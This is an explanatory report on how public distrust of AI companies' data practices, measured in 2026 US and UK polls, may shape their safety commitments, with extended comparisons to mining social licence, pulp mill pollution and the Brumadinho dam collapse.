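# Public hostility over data practices and its effect on AI companies' safety commitments

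## What a social licence is, and what people now think of AI companies

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are unpopular in the United States and Britain, partly because of their data practices. This term covers how they collect, buy, copy, keep and use text, images, records and user conversations, and what they let customers do with data. These companies also make safety commitments, which are public promises to test for, limit or report serious dangers from AI models. For example, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) usually publishes a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

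Public anger about data practices matters for AI companies' safety promises because a promise is of little use to a company unless other people believe it. People who think a company took their work or records without asking may not be inclined to believe what it says about anything else.

### Legitimacy and social licence

Legitimacy is the belief, among people affected by a company's power, that the company rightly holds and uses that power. The idea comes from political sociology, and the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies it to AI in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). He distinguishes it from alignment, which concerns how AI systems perform, meaning whether they pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Legitimacy depends on who had the right to choose those objectives and whether the people who live with the results accept that right.

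Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about content and publishes its reasons. In Abiri's account, a company can use such procedures to make its decisions less arbitrary, but not to justify being the one that decides. Abiri argues that this justification requires some link to a political community, such as binding public law or a channel through which affected people help shape the rules.

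If the distinction applies to frontier labs, a lab could keep every promise in its safety policy and still have no legitimacy in the eyes of a novelist whose books it copied. The novelist wants to know who gave the lab the right to use the books, which a policy about danger does not address. Abiri argues mostly from platforms and search engines, so applying the distinction to safety policies is an inference, but it is a reason to doubt that safety commitments are the natural remedy for hostility over data.

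A social licence is the continuing informal acceptance of a company or industry by the people it affects, as distinct from legal permission. Researchers first developed the idea by studying mines and the communities near them. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, apply it to AI, mainly to data centres, and describe it as an approval that companies have to earn because no statute grants it. Acceptance is weaker than legitimacy, since a town may tolerate a mine that it thinks should not be there because the mine pays wages.

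Medical ethics has its own version of the term, which fits data practices more closely. It means permission to use people's data without individual consent for a socially beneficial purpose. Pierce, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the Social Licence of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, trace it to debates in the late 1970s over whether researchers could ever use patients' records without asking each patient. Bioethicists broadly agreed that they could if the public benefit was large enough, for instance to track an epidemic. Pierce and colleagues ask whether any such licence covers "scraping", the bulk copying of public web pages to train language models. This involves asking whether people object to the lack of consent, and whether they see a benefit that would make up for it. The surveys below are relevant to both questions.

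### Four tests of a credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can check and that the promiser would lose something by breaking or withdrawing. Four tests distinguish a credible commitment from a statement of good intentions.

1. Outsiders can check it. "We take safety seriously" fails. "An independent laboratory will test each model before release and publish its findings" passes, if the laboratory really has access.
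2. Breaking it is costly. The cost may be a fine, a breach of contract, a lost customer or the resignation of staff who joined because of the promise.
3. The company cannot quietly withdraw it. A promise on a web page that the company can edit overnight is weak. A notice period, or a public record of every past version, makes it stronger.
4. It exceeds the legal minimum. The usual phrase for this is "beyond compliance", doing more than the law requires.

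The last test differs in kind from the others. A promise that merely repeats the law can be believable, because courts can enforce it, but it doesn't show what the company would do voluntarily. A commitment can also stop passing this test with its wording unchanged, if a new law requires what the company promised. All four tests are matters of degree, and most real promises pass some and fail others.

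### What the 2026 surveys found

Poll results on AI vary with the wording of the question, so a single poll is a poor guide to opinion. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) therefore compares five US surveys that recruited people at random. Four are from Pew Research Center (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The fifth is an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, whose headline result appears in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

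| Survey | Dates in 2026 and sample | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew (McClain and Park) | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | none |
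| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Ipsos (Political Wire) | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | none |

Much of the spread between these polls comes from whether the pollster offered a middle answer. A third or more of Americans favoured AI when there was no middle answer, compared with 9% when Pew and Gallup offered one. An AI company and its critics could each quote an accurate figure from this table and give very different impressions of public opinion. Opinion leans negative in every row, though, and strong opinions are mostly negative. Roser notes that 17% of people in the Ipsos poll called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good".

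Public concern about AI has risen unevenly. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited and 18% said the reverse, a ratio of about two to one, compared with more than five to one now. (Pew's 2021 question was worded slightly differently and came with a short definition of AI.) McClain and Park's yearly figures show that nearly all the growth in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. It has hardly moved since, except among adults under 30, where it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

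Hostility is not worldwide. Trust in AI remains high in China and in parts of Asia and Latin America, according to *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* (Staunstrup, 2026), a Swedish business report on international polling.

### Disliking AI and distrusting its makers

People can like a technology and still think badly of the firms that sell it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted on February 17–23, 2026, that asked about both. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years. Asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none". The gap between these figures means that at least 19% of adults lack confidence in the companies without predicting that AI will be bad for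 society.

Pew also found 59% in 2024, when the parties barely differed. By 2026 the figure was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Gallup measures trust in businesses of every kind that use AI. Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) put the share with "some" or "a lot" of trust at 31%, up 10 points since 2023, and it then slipped to 27% in 2026. Across these surveys, distrust has been high and fairly steady rather than rising every year.

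People give harsher answers when asked about named individuals. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes a poll for the broadcaster CNBC in which over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 said which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust". Only 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who did best.

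In Britain, YouGov asked about AI companies directly and found that three in five people were negative about them (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). YouGov polls a panel of volunteers, a method that Roser's comparison excludes, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Both industries trade legally and profitably, so low esteem does not by itself amount to the loss of a social licence. Many people also accept AI companies' products despite distrusting the companies, and 49% of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots.

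### How much of the hostility concerns data

Privacy is among the most widely shared worries in surveys that ask about more than one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to rate AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life over ten years, then subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting benefit. Personal privacy and data security scored −63, with 69% expecting harm and 6% expecting benefit. The same respondents gave employment and jobs −47. An earlier group gave household utility costs −24 and the creative arts −21. The Center warns against reading the areas as one ranking because they came from two rounds of polling.

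British figures are similar. The Office for National Statistics, or ONS (2026), surveyed 3,510 adults on June 3–28 and asked them to pick from a list of ways AI could harm them. 77% picked the use of their personal data without consent, and 81% picked the difficulty of telling fake news from real. Slightly under half of those below 50 picked a risk to their job. 41% of respondents could see no positive impact AI might have on their lives. Pierce and colleagues describe a bargain in which people forgo consent in return for a public benefit, and these answers are bad for the companies on both consent and benefit.

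This evidence shows that the worry is common, but not that it causes the hostility. "Privacy and data security" covers hackers and government surveillance as well as anything an AI company does itself. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of heavy AI users and 68% of non-users expected harm to privacy, yet 54% of non-users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. A worry that both groups share equally cannot explain why their overall views differ. The same is true of jobs, where the figures were 57% and 58%.

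The timing of the recent change in opinion favours worry about jobs as the explanation. Among adults under 30, whose concern has grown fastest, the share telling Pew that AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. There is no comparable series on worry about data practices. Complaints about electricity and local building seem to change independently of opinion of AI, since opposition to nearby data centres rose 12 points between Annenberg's two survey rounds while opinion of AI stayed the same.

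The closest thing to direct evidence that data worries change what people do comes from the half of American adults who do not use chatbots. Pew asked them about five possible reasons, and 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major one. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, and distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%. This means that a little over a quarter of all American adults do not use chatbots and call data concerns a major reason, or about four in ten if those who called them a minor reason are included.

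None of the figures in these surveys covers the copying of books, art or code to train models, or training on users' chats. Annenberg asked what AI will do to the creative arts, but a person could answer pessimistically without knowing that models learn from copied work. Anger among authors and artists may be intense but limited to too few people to show up in a national sample. On present evidence, data practices could explain a good part of the steady distrust but little of the recent souring among young people, and nobody can put a percentage on either.

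### Commitment, secrecy and capture

A company that faces this kind of hostility might respond in three ways, which serve as rival hypotheses.

On the commitment hypothesis, hostility pushes companies toward credible promises, because they want acceptance back and cheap words will not buy it.

Under the secrecy hypothesis, AI companies respond to public hostility by telling people less. Secrecy here means withholding information that a company used to publish, or could easily publish, in order to avoid a public reaction. Abiri distinguishes opacity caused by the complexity of the models from opacity that companies choose by invoking trade secrets. Even chosen opacity isn't always secrecy in this sense, because a lab that hides a training method from its competitors is protecting an advantage, regardless of public opinion.

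The capture hypothesis is that companies try to influence the people who write the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the laws or regulators that govern it away from the public interest and toward its own. Ordinary lobbying is not necessarily capture, since a company may argue for a law that is good for everyone. Companies can also head off regulation by adopting voluntary limits so that demand for a stricter law fades. This tactic falls between capture and commitment, because the limits may be real and still protect the public less than the law would have. Federal preemption, by contrast, works through law, with a US national statute overriding state laws on the same subject. It can serve capture if the national rule is weaker than the state rules it replaces.

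The three responses can occur together. In the same year, different departments of one company could open its models to outside testers, stop describing its training data and fund a campaign against a bill. Hostility may also have no effect, with labs setting their safety policies in response to competitors, costs and their own researchers. Any case for one of the three hypotheses has to show that it explains the evidence better than this alternative does.

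### Whether distrust weakens a company's power to commit

Hostility may weaken a company's ability to make a safety promise that works, even where it strengthens the company's wish to make one. It would do this most directly by making people less likely to believe the promise. Suppose a promise costs the company *c* to keep and would bring in *b*, in customers, recruits and patient regulators, if everyone who mattered believed it. If only a share *p* of them believe it, the promise pays when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Hostility lowers *p*, so a promise that was worth making at *p* = 0.8 may be a waste of money at *p* = 0.3. A rational company that expects disbelief will therefore promise less.

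Lawsuits add another problem. When a company is sued over where its data came from, anything it has published about how it builds models may help the other side. Lawyers will advise saying less, and their caution can spread from documents about data to documents about safety, which often describe the same systems. Lawsuits also take up the time of senior managers, who can commit the company to expensive measures. That last argument looks the weakest of the three, because a rich company can hire more lawyers and managers, though its chief executive's time is still limited.

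The opposite argument starts from the same low *p*. If an outside check raises the share of believers from *p* to *q*, the company gains (*q* − *p*) × *b*. A trusted company that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 gains a tenth of *b*, while a distrusted one that moves from 0.3 to 0.7 gains four tenths. The distrusted company therefore has more reason to invite inspectors in, because it has to rely on their credibility rather than its own.

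The two arguments disagree about *q*, that is, whether people who distrust the company will believe the inspector. If suspicion spreads to the inspector and *q* reaches only 0.4, the distrusted company gains no more from the check than the trusted one did. The polling is mixed. In the Quinnipiac survey, 76% of Americans said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and in Bentley University and Gallup's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024), 57% said such transparency would reduce their concerns. Those answers suggest a high *q*, although it is easy to tell a pollster that openness would help. But 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government, the most obvious inspector, to regulate AI effectively, which is a worse score than the companies got.

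The general public may also be the wrong audience to measure. A safety commitment is often meant for regulators, corporate customers and a lab's own staff, a few thousand people who can read a technical report and whose trust national surveys don't measure. If they still believe the company as public opinion worsens, hostility would damage its ability to make credible commitments less than the polls imply, and would act mainly through legislators and courts.

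## Mines and pulp mills: what companies did when neighbours turned against them

Mining companies faced hostile neighbours decades before AI chatbots existed, and researchers have studied both what makes people accept a mine and what their anger costs. Research on paper mills shows the company's side more closely, because one group of researchers visited mills and asked managers why they had spent more than the law required. Companies in these industries have responded with commitment, secrecy and capture, and also in a fourth way, by paying for the conflict and carrying on.

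### What makes neighbours accept a mine

In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) present a widely cited model of how a mine gets its social licence. They surveyed people in an Australian mining region over time and found three things that affected acceptance of the mine by raising or lowering trust in the company. People trusted the company less if they thought the mine had harmed local social infrastructure, such as housing and health services. They trusted it more if their contact with its staff had been good and if they thought it dealt with them fairly, for example by listening to them before making decisions.

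The method, path analysis, estimates the strength of each link and multiplies the estimates along the path. Suppose a one-point rise in perceived fairness goes with a rise of *a* points in trust, and each point of trust goes with *b* points of acceptance. A one-point rise in fairness then goes with a rise of *a* × *b* points in acceptance through trust. With invented values of 0.5 and 0.6, that is 0.3 points. If *b* were close to zero, fair treatment could build plenty of trust without doing much to increase acceptance of the mine.

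In a master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) tested the model on 403 people living near a mine in southern Portugal and found the same general pattern. Kleene also separated trust in the company's integrity from trust in its competence, and found that each had its own effects. The distinction is useful for AI companies, which many people may think brilliant but unprincipled. But the mine was popular, with an average approval of 8.2 out of 10 and only 12% of people giving it five or less. Data like these help explain why contented neighbours approve of a mine, but they are a poor guide to winning back angry ones. People may also describe a mine's behaviour as fair because they already like the mine.

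Most people who dislike AI companies have never met anyone who works for one, so a study of attitudes to a whole industry is a closer match. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. They asked respondents whether the industry shared its benefits fairly and treated the public fairly, and whether they had confidence in the laws and regulators that governed it. All three factors affected acceptance of mining, both directly and through trust, though their relative weight differed between countries. Ratings on all three were fairly low in every country.

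An industry's acceptance also depends partly on public confidence in the government's ability to hold it to account. In a survey described in *Building trust is key to mining's social licence*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Australians rated the capacity of governments or legislation to hold mining to account below the middle of the scale. A decade later, CSIRO (2024) still found a strong link between trust in the industry and procedural fairness. If AI works the same way, a company that lobbies for a weak regulator weakens one basis for its own acceptance, at least among people who notice.

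Unlike these surveys, an experiment can establish cause and effect. *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects* (McCrea, Walton and Measham, 2018) reports an experiment in which 1,221 people in regional Australia were shown a letter from an invented company that wanted to open a mine nearby. Every letter gave the basic facts. Some, chosen at random, added a forecast of 200 to 400 local jobs, some added a description of the law and a promise of a committee with a majority of residents, and some added both. The material on the law and the committee slightly raised trust and acceptance and made people slightly less inclined to oppose the mine. The jobs forecast made people expect slightly more benefits but had no direct effect on trust or acceptance.

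This result gives the commitment hypothesis mixed support. An offer of some say in decisions, backed by law, raised acceptance more than an offer of jobs did. But the company had only written a letter, and readers could not tell whether the committee would ever meet. Apparently a company can gain a little acceptance just by making a promise, at least from people who have no history with it.

### What conflict costs a mining company

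*Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) draws on an analysis of 50 conflicts between mines and communities and on interviews with 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies. Protesters blockaded 25 of the mines. Fifteen conflicts ended with the project suspended or abandoned, and at least one person died in 21. The paper covers only conflicts that had dragged on or escalated and that left enough documents to study, so these proportions are a poor guide to the average mine.

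Delay was the most frequent cost. Several interviewees said that a large mine, costing $3–5 billion to build, loses roughly $20 million in net present value (what the lost future income is worth today) for each week that a conflict holds up production. A nine-month delay at a Latin American mine added $750 million, about the same weekly rate, according to the mine's accounts. Protesters can cause such losses with far less money. In one case they shut down a few power lines, which stopped the whole operation at a cost of $750,000 a day.

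Of the losses these disputes caused, companies most often overlooked senior staff's time. One company assumed that the manager of a mine or similar asset would spend 5% of the working week on disputes with outsiders, but in one Asia-Pacific country managers spent 35–50%. At other companies, operations that brought in 10% of income or less took up more than 80% of senior managers' time. These figures make it more plausible that lawsuits over data could crowd out safety work at an AI company.

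A company's response to a conflict depends heavily on when the conflict starts. Before it has spent much money on a site, a company is more likely to withdraw or redesign the project. At Quellaveco in southern Peru, farmers feared that a planned copper mine would take their water and permanently move the region's main river. After a long negotiation run by the regional government, Anglo American agreed to find water elsewhere and to restore the river when mining ended. The estimated cost of the mine rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. Once a mine is running, changes are expensive, and both the company and the government have revenue to protect. Companies then tend to make smaller changes or pay for community projects, which compensate people for the damage without reducing it.

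Some companies do neither and budget for conflict instead. Franks and colleagues found one that had added a 50% margin to its construction budget to cover delays from community conflict. They warn that a company can become very good at estimating what conflict will cost, much as it might for bad weather, without ever dealing with the causes. An AI company could treat lawsuits over data the same way.

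Estimating the cost of the problem did help elsewhere. One company reviewed a dozen of its projects, scaled up the results, and attributed more than $6 billion of costs over two years to community conflict, permit delays and politics. Its board took notice, and the staff who dealt with communities got more support. But such interest often fades. Staff responsible for environmental and social matters reported that they could get money and a hearing during a crisis, but that their influence shrank again afterwards. A promise made during a scandal may therefore need backing, such as a contract, a law or a published deadline, if it is to last.

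### Fourteen pulp mills

The best evidence on why a company would do more than the law requires comes from Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*. They studied 14 mills that made bleached paper pulp in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, campaigners and others. Pulp was a hard test for the power of public opinion because the mills competed fiercely, made profits only in some years, and could rarely charge more for pulp from a cleaner mill.

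In their account, a mill needs a legal and an economic licence as well as a social one. The legal licence consists of permits and the laws behind them, and the economic licence is the demand of investors, lenders and customers that the mill stay profitable. Each of the three can strengthen or limit the others. For instance, New Zealand's Resource Management Act gave residents the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit, and one mill then faced 169 submissions and 32 speakers at public hearings. Because residents could delay a new process for years, mills had a strong reason to find out what residents wanted.

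One mill spent $13 million on an odour control system that no law required. It had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints about smell a year, and at the time of the interview it had received about 50 so far that year. A manager said, "The driver is to pacify the community." Managers at other mills gave similar accounts. One was considering condensers to remove a plume of harmless steam (99.5% water) because thousands of motorists could see it from a busy road.

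The odour system does well on all four tests of a credible commitment. People can check it by smell, and few promises about AI are as easy for the public to verify. Complaints would return if the mill stopped running the system. The mill can't quietly take back the $13 million, and no law required the system.

Gunningham and colleagues also compared water pollution with permit limits at nine mills in the United States and Canada. Discharges averaged 38% of the limit for biological oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste, and 36% for suspended solids. These averages are weaker evidence of social pressure than the odour system, because fear of the regulator alone could lead a mill to build spare treatment capacity so that a breakdown doesn't push it over the limit. The researchers could not quantify the social pressure at each mill, so their explanation rests largely on what people told them.

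Their comparison of two mills in the same US state is more persuasive, because both were subject to the same laws and agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and close to several environmental groups, and its environmental record was excellent. The other was the main employer in a remote company town, and its record was comparatively poor even though it appears to have been better funded. Two mills are a very small sample, but differences in law or money, the obvious alternative explanations, don't account for the gap.

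Some managers resisted. One mill did so even though local hostility was already threatening its finances. Local groups were considering legal action and seemed likely to block a new waste dump, which would have forced the company to ship its waste a long way at much greater cost. Management briefly tried talking to them, then stopped, apparently on orders from head office, and no longer let community groups visit. The mill's environmental manager called many of the complaints legitimate and spoke of "a huge trust-chasm".

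Another company gave up secrecy after trying it. Describing its approach ten years earlier, its environmental manager said, "We built a virtual wall around ourselves". The company was making large improvements, but nobody outside heard about them, so the campaigners' account was the only one in circulation. It eventually began telling the public what it had done and what it planned to do, and was heavily criticised at first. This is the manager's account and may be flattering, but it suggests that secrecy works badly for a company with something good to report. That may also apply to AI companies that say little about their data.

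The research also found that companies can use local goodwill to influence a regulator. One manager described a dispute with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over the clean-up of a contaminated site, in which local environmental groups took the company's side and helped it reach a settlement that saved millions of dollars. The company was pushing to start the clean-up, so this was not really a case of regulatory capture. A clearer case is an asbestos mine that Gunningham had studied years before, where regulators were so close to the company that they warned it of inspections, and both could ignore complaints about dust far above the legal limit. Neighbours have no direct way to enforce a social licence and often depend on officials to act, so when a regulator is captured they have nobody to complain to.

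### Smell and dioxin

Neighbours mostly pressed the mills about things they could smell or see. The smell of a pulp mill does very little harm by the measures regulators normally use. Dioxin, which forms when a mill bleaches pulp with chlorine, is extremely toxic and persistent, and nobody can detect it without instruments. Local pressure brought odour controls and less discoloured water, but reducing dioxin took much more than local pressure.

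Before dioxin could become a public issue for pulp mills, chemists had to be able to measure it at very low levels, and people had to know already that it was dangerous. Gunningham and colleagues think that without this earlier publicity, its discovery in mill discharges would have interested only a few scientists. In November 1988 dioxins were found in shellfish near a mill in British Columbia. Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned hard, and the province tightened its rules the next year. In 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, the group that includes dioxin, from their discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace meanwhile organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some customers began asking Canadian mills for pulp made without chlorine.

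Mills in British Columbia discharged between 0.6 and 6 kilograms of these compounds per ton of pulp in 1991, and between about 0.2 and 0.7 by 1998. The decrease was far larger than in the United States, which had no such rule. But American mills also sold less to Europe, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the law and how much from customers.

The campaigners had an unusual advantage because nappies, coffee filters and tampons contained traces of dioxin, which gave shoppers who lived nowhere near a mill a personal reason to care. An American mill that made pulp for nappies cut its emissions much further than the other American mills in the study, because its European customers were worried. A boycott is much harder to organise when the hazard leaves no trace in the product.

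### When pressure fails

Companies were also reluctant to spend far more than their competitors in response to social pressure. Champion, an American paper company, put $330 million into its mill at Canton, North Carolina, and reduced its chlorinated discharges to well below what the EPA later required. Pulp prices then fell while the mill had much higher capital costs than its rivals, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company invested early in pulp made entirely without chlorine, but customers wouldn't pay extra for it. The company replaced its managing director, and other mills noticed what had happened.

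Gunningham and colleagues conclude that investors will rarely support very costly environmental measures that don't pay for themselves unless regulation forces competitors to spend as much. Economists' models of when companies adopt voluntary limits include a similar calculation. If the same holds for frontier AI labs, public pressure might get a lab to run a cheap safety test, but getting it to delay a valuable model for long would probably take a rule that also bound its rivals.

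The same three researchers later studied an industry in which social pressure achieved very little. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009) concerns small American trucking firms and their diesel exhaust, a serious health hazard. These firms were numerous and competed hard, and whether they ran newer, cleaner trucks depended mainly on economics. People can see and smell diesel exhaust, so the explanation that fits dioxin doesn't work here. Social pressure was weak because a town with bad air had no particular trucking firm to blame, and a small firm had little public reputation to lose.

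### The case against the social licence

John Owen and Deanna Kemp's 2013 article *Social licence and mining* argues that the idea of a social licence serves the mining companies. In their view, the industry took up the term in response to opposition and uses it to mean that opposition is low enough for work to continue. A company that thinks like this will try to prevent protests and may treat their absence as consent, but it has little reason to ask what people want from a mine that may be there for decades.

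The origin of the phrase supports them to some extent. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, note that it is usually credited to Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, who was concerned with managing social and political risk. Their review of the research also describes companies that claim a licence by treating every issue as local and marginalising dissent. They add that disapproval has no effect on a project if people are afraid to express it or have no power over the company. A lack of protest around a mine may therefore reflect approval, fear or helplessness.

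One reply is to define the term more strictly by basing it on consent, meaning a community's right to refuse a project in advance. Several researchers whom Stuart and colleagues discuss favour this, and they also think that a better understanding of how companies earn acceptance would make false claims to it harder to sustain. Villagers at Lanjigarh in India had something close to a right of refusal after the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a bauxite mine could go ahead only if the local village councils agreed. Franks and colleagues record that all 12 refused. But the villagers got this power from a court, so the example also supports much of Owen and Kemp's point about what informal acceptance is worth.

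Another reply is that motives may not matter very much. The managers who spent $13 million on odour control wanted to pacify the town, and the town got cleaner air. Many of the people Franks, Kemp and their colleagues interviewed thought that talking about costs was the way to get senior managers to listen, although they warned against relying on costs alone. This argument about motives seems right for the odour system, which stayed in place whatever the managers felt, but it is less reassuring for promises that a company can drop once people calm down.

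Owen and Kemp are most convincing when they argue that a lack of protest doesn't show that people accept a company. The same must be true of AI companies. If someone uses a chatbot because an employer requires it, that doesn't show they approve of how the AI company got its data.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies have no single site where their critics can stop work. Neighbours can delay a data centre much as villagers can delay a mine, but they mostly care about electricity, water and noise. Blocking a data centre doesn't undo the copying of a book, and the company may be able to build somewhere else. In a dispute over data, the closest equivalent to the $20 million a week that delays can cost a mine is a court order or an award of damages.

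People with a grievance over data are also scattered. A writer in Leeds and a photographer in Ohio may have the same complaint without knowing of each other, and neither may have lost enough to justify years of litigation. Gunningham and colleagues point out that even a town needs some organisation to agree on its demands. Authors' associations, publishers and class-action lawyers can provide that organisation, so they seem more likely than the general public to win concessions.

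In this respect people whose work went into training data are like people who breathe truck exhaust. But unlike trucking firms, frontier labs are few and many people know their names, so they have reputations to protect. Blame may spread too widely, since people often judge an unfamiliar company by its industry, according to Stuart and colleagues. A lab that is careful with data could be blamed for the behaviour of one that isn't, which would give it less reason to be careful.

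Users can leave an AI company more easily than a family can move away from a mill, so a boycott is possible. The German campaign against chlorine-bleached paper suggests that customers can sometimes force changes that neighbours can't. But the half of American adults who don't use chatbots have no subscription to cancel, and someone who quietly switches to a competitor doesn't explain why. Large corporate customers are more like the European paper buyers. They can write demands about data or safety testing into a contract, and a company that loses them will find out why.

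Critics of AI companies' data practices are at a disadvantage because they started late. Companies had copied much of their training data before most people knew about it, and no public permit stage gave authors a chance to object. In mining, conflict that starts this late tends to bring compensation and modest changes. Data disputes will probably have similar results, though critics may have a better chance of getting companies to redesign models they have not yet trained.

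The most important difference for safety commitments is that the public cannot see the hazards. People learn almost nothing from using a chatbot about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Dioxin is also invisible, but it is in one respect easier to expose, because an independent chemist can test shellfish without the mill's permission. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company lets them. Public anger alone is therefore more likely to change things that people can see, such as privacy settings and labels on AI-generated images. A company could satisfy many of its critics with such changes and leave its safety testing as it was.

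It matters whether people who distrust a company would believe outside inspectors. Stuart and colleagues report that people give more weight to sources they consider unbiased, such as independent technical reports. They also report that bad news affects people more than good news, and that people favour information that fits what they already think. An inspector's criticism of an unpopular AI company would therefore probably influence people more than an inspector's approval. This weakens the case for inviting inspectors in to regain trust, though it makes them more useful to the public.

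Mining also has an invisible hazard, because the dams that hold its waste can look sound until they fail. The industry agreed on a global standard for these dams only after one collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil.

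## The Brumadinho dam collapse and the mining industry's safety standard

Tailings are the wet, finely ground rock, often containing chemicals, that is left after a mine crushes its ore and removes the metal. Mines produce about 13 billion tonnes of tailings a year, according to the Mining.com article *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*. They usually keep the tailings behind a dam, which they raise in stages as the waste piles up. In an upstream dam, a relatively cheap design, each new stage of the wall stands partly on waste already there. If that waste is loose and wet, it can liquefy, suddenly losing its strength and flowing.

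### The collapse and the certificate

On January 25, 2019, an upstream dam liquefied at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. According to the case study *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*, the dam collapsed in less than ten seconds and released 9.7 million cubic metres of waste, which buried a canteen where miners were having lunch and then destroyed homes and farms. The collapse killed 272 people. Less than four years earlier, another dam had collapsed in the same region, near Mariana, at a joint venture between Vale and BHP.

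Vale had documents saying that the dam was stable. BTW Media describes three declarations of stability in 2018, in March, June and September. Brazil's mining agency attributed the September declaration to an independent audit. The auditor was a separate company, but Vale paid it. Vale's own inspection in December reported no safety problem.

This arrangement gives auditors a poor incentive. Suppose an auditor would lose a $100,000 contract by refusing to sign, and $50 million if it signed and the dam then failed. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, signing has an expected cost of $50,000, so an auditor that cared only about money would sign. Most engineers care about more than money, but a mining company can choose which engineers to hire.

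The auditor may also have made an honest mistake. A panel of four experts found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure", according to Mining Weekly's *Vale dam disaster partially caused by excess water, panel report says*, although critics of Vale say there were plenty of warnings. The panel's task was to find the technical causes, not to assess anyone's responsibility, as The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* points out, so its report doesn't settle whether the audit was negligent.

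### What the investors demanded

Six days after the collapse, a group of investors called for a new global standard for tailings dams, to be written independently of the industry. The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds led the group, which grew to 112 investors managing over $14 trillion. In late February the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), a trade body for some of the largest mining companies, promised to establish a standard. A month later it agreed to share control of the project with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network that the Church of England and Swedish funds represented.

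*Towards Zero Harm* (Oberle, Brereton and Mihaylova, 2020), the official collection of papers on the project, says this arrangement was meant to assure the public that the industry wasn't in charge, at a time when the industry needed to regain the trust of communities and investors. The commitment hypothesis predicts this, though the organisers of such a project would probably describe it this way whatever the companies' motives were.

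The investors also wanted to know where the dams were. In April 2019 they began writing to 727 mining, oil and gas companies with 20 questions about each dam. They asked how high it was, how the company had built it, whether an independent engineer had ever had concerns about its stability, and whether anyone had studied what a collapse would do downstream. Companies had 45 days to publish the answers on their websites, with the approval of the chief executive or chair.

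Just under half of the companies had replied by March 2020. Of these, 152 said they had tailings dams, and together they made up about 83% of the listed mining industry by market value. Many of those that didn't reply were probably small or had no dams. The investors and their partners put the answers into a free public database covering more than 1,700 sites. Companies reported that over 10% of the sites had had a stability problem at some point. The rate was higher for upstream dams, even after researchers allowed for age, size and earthquake risk.

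Very little of this information had been public before. Many companies published it within a few months, so cost can't have been the main reason for withholding it.

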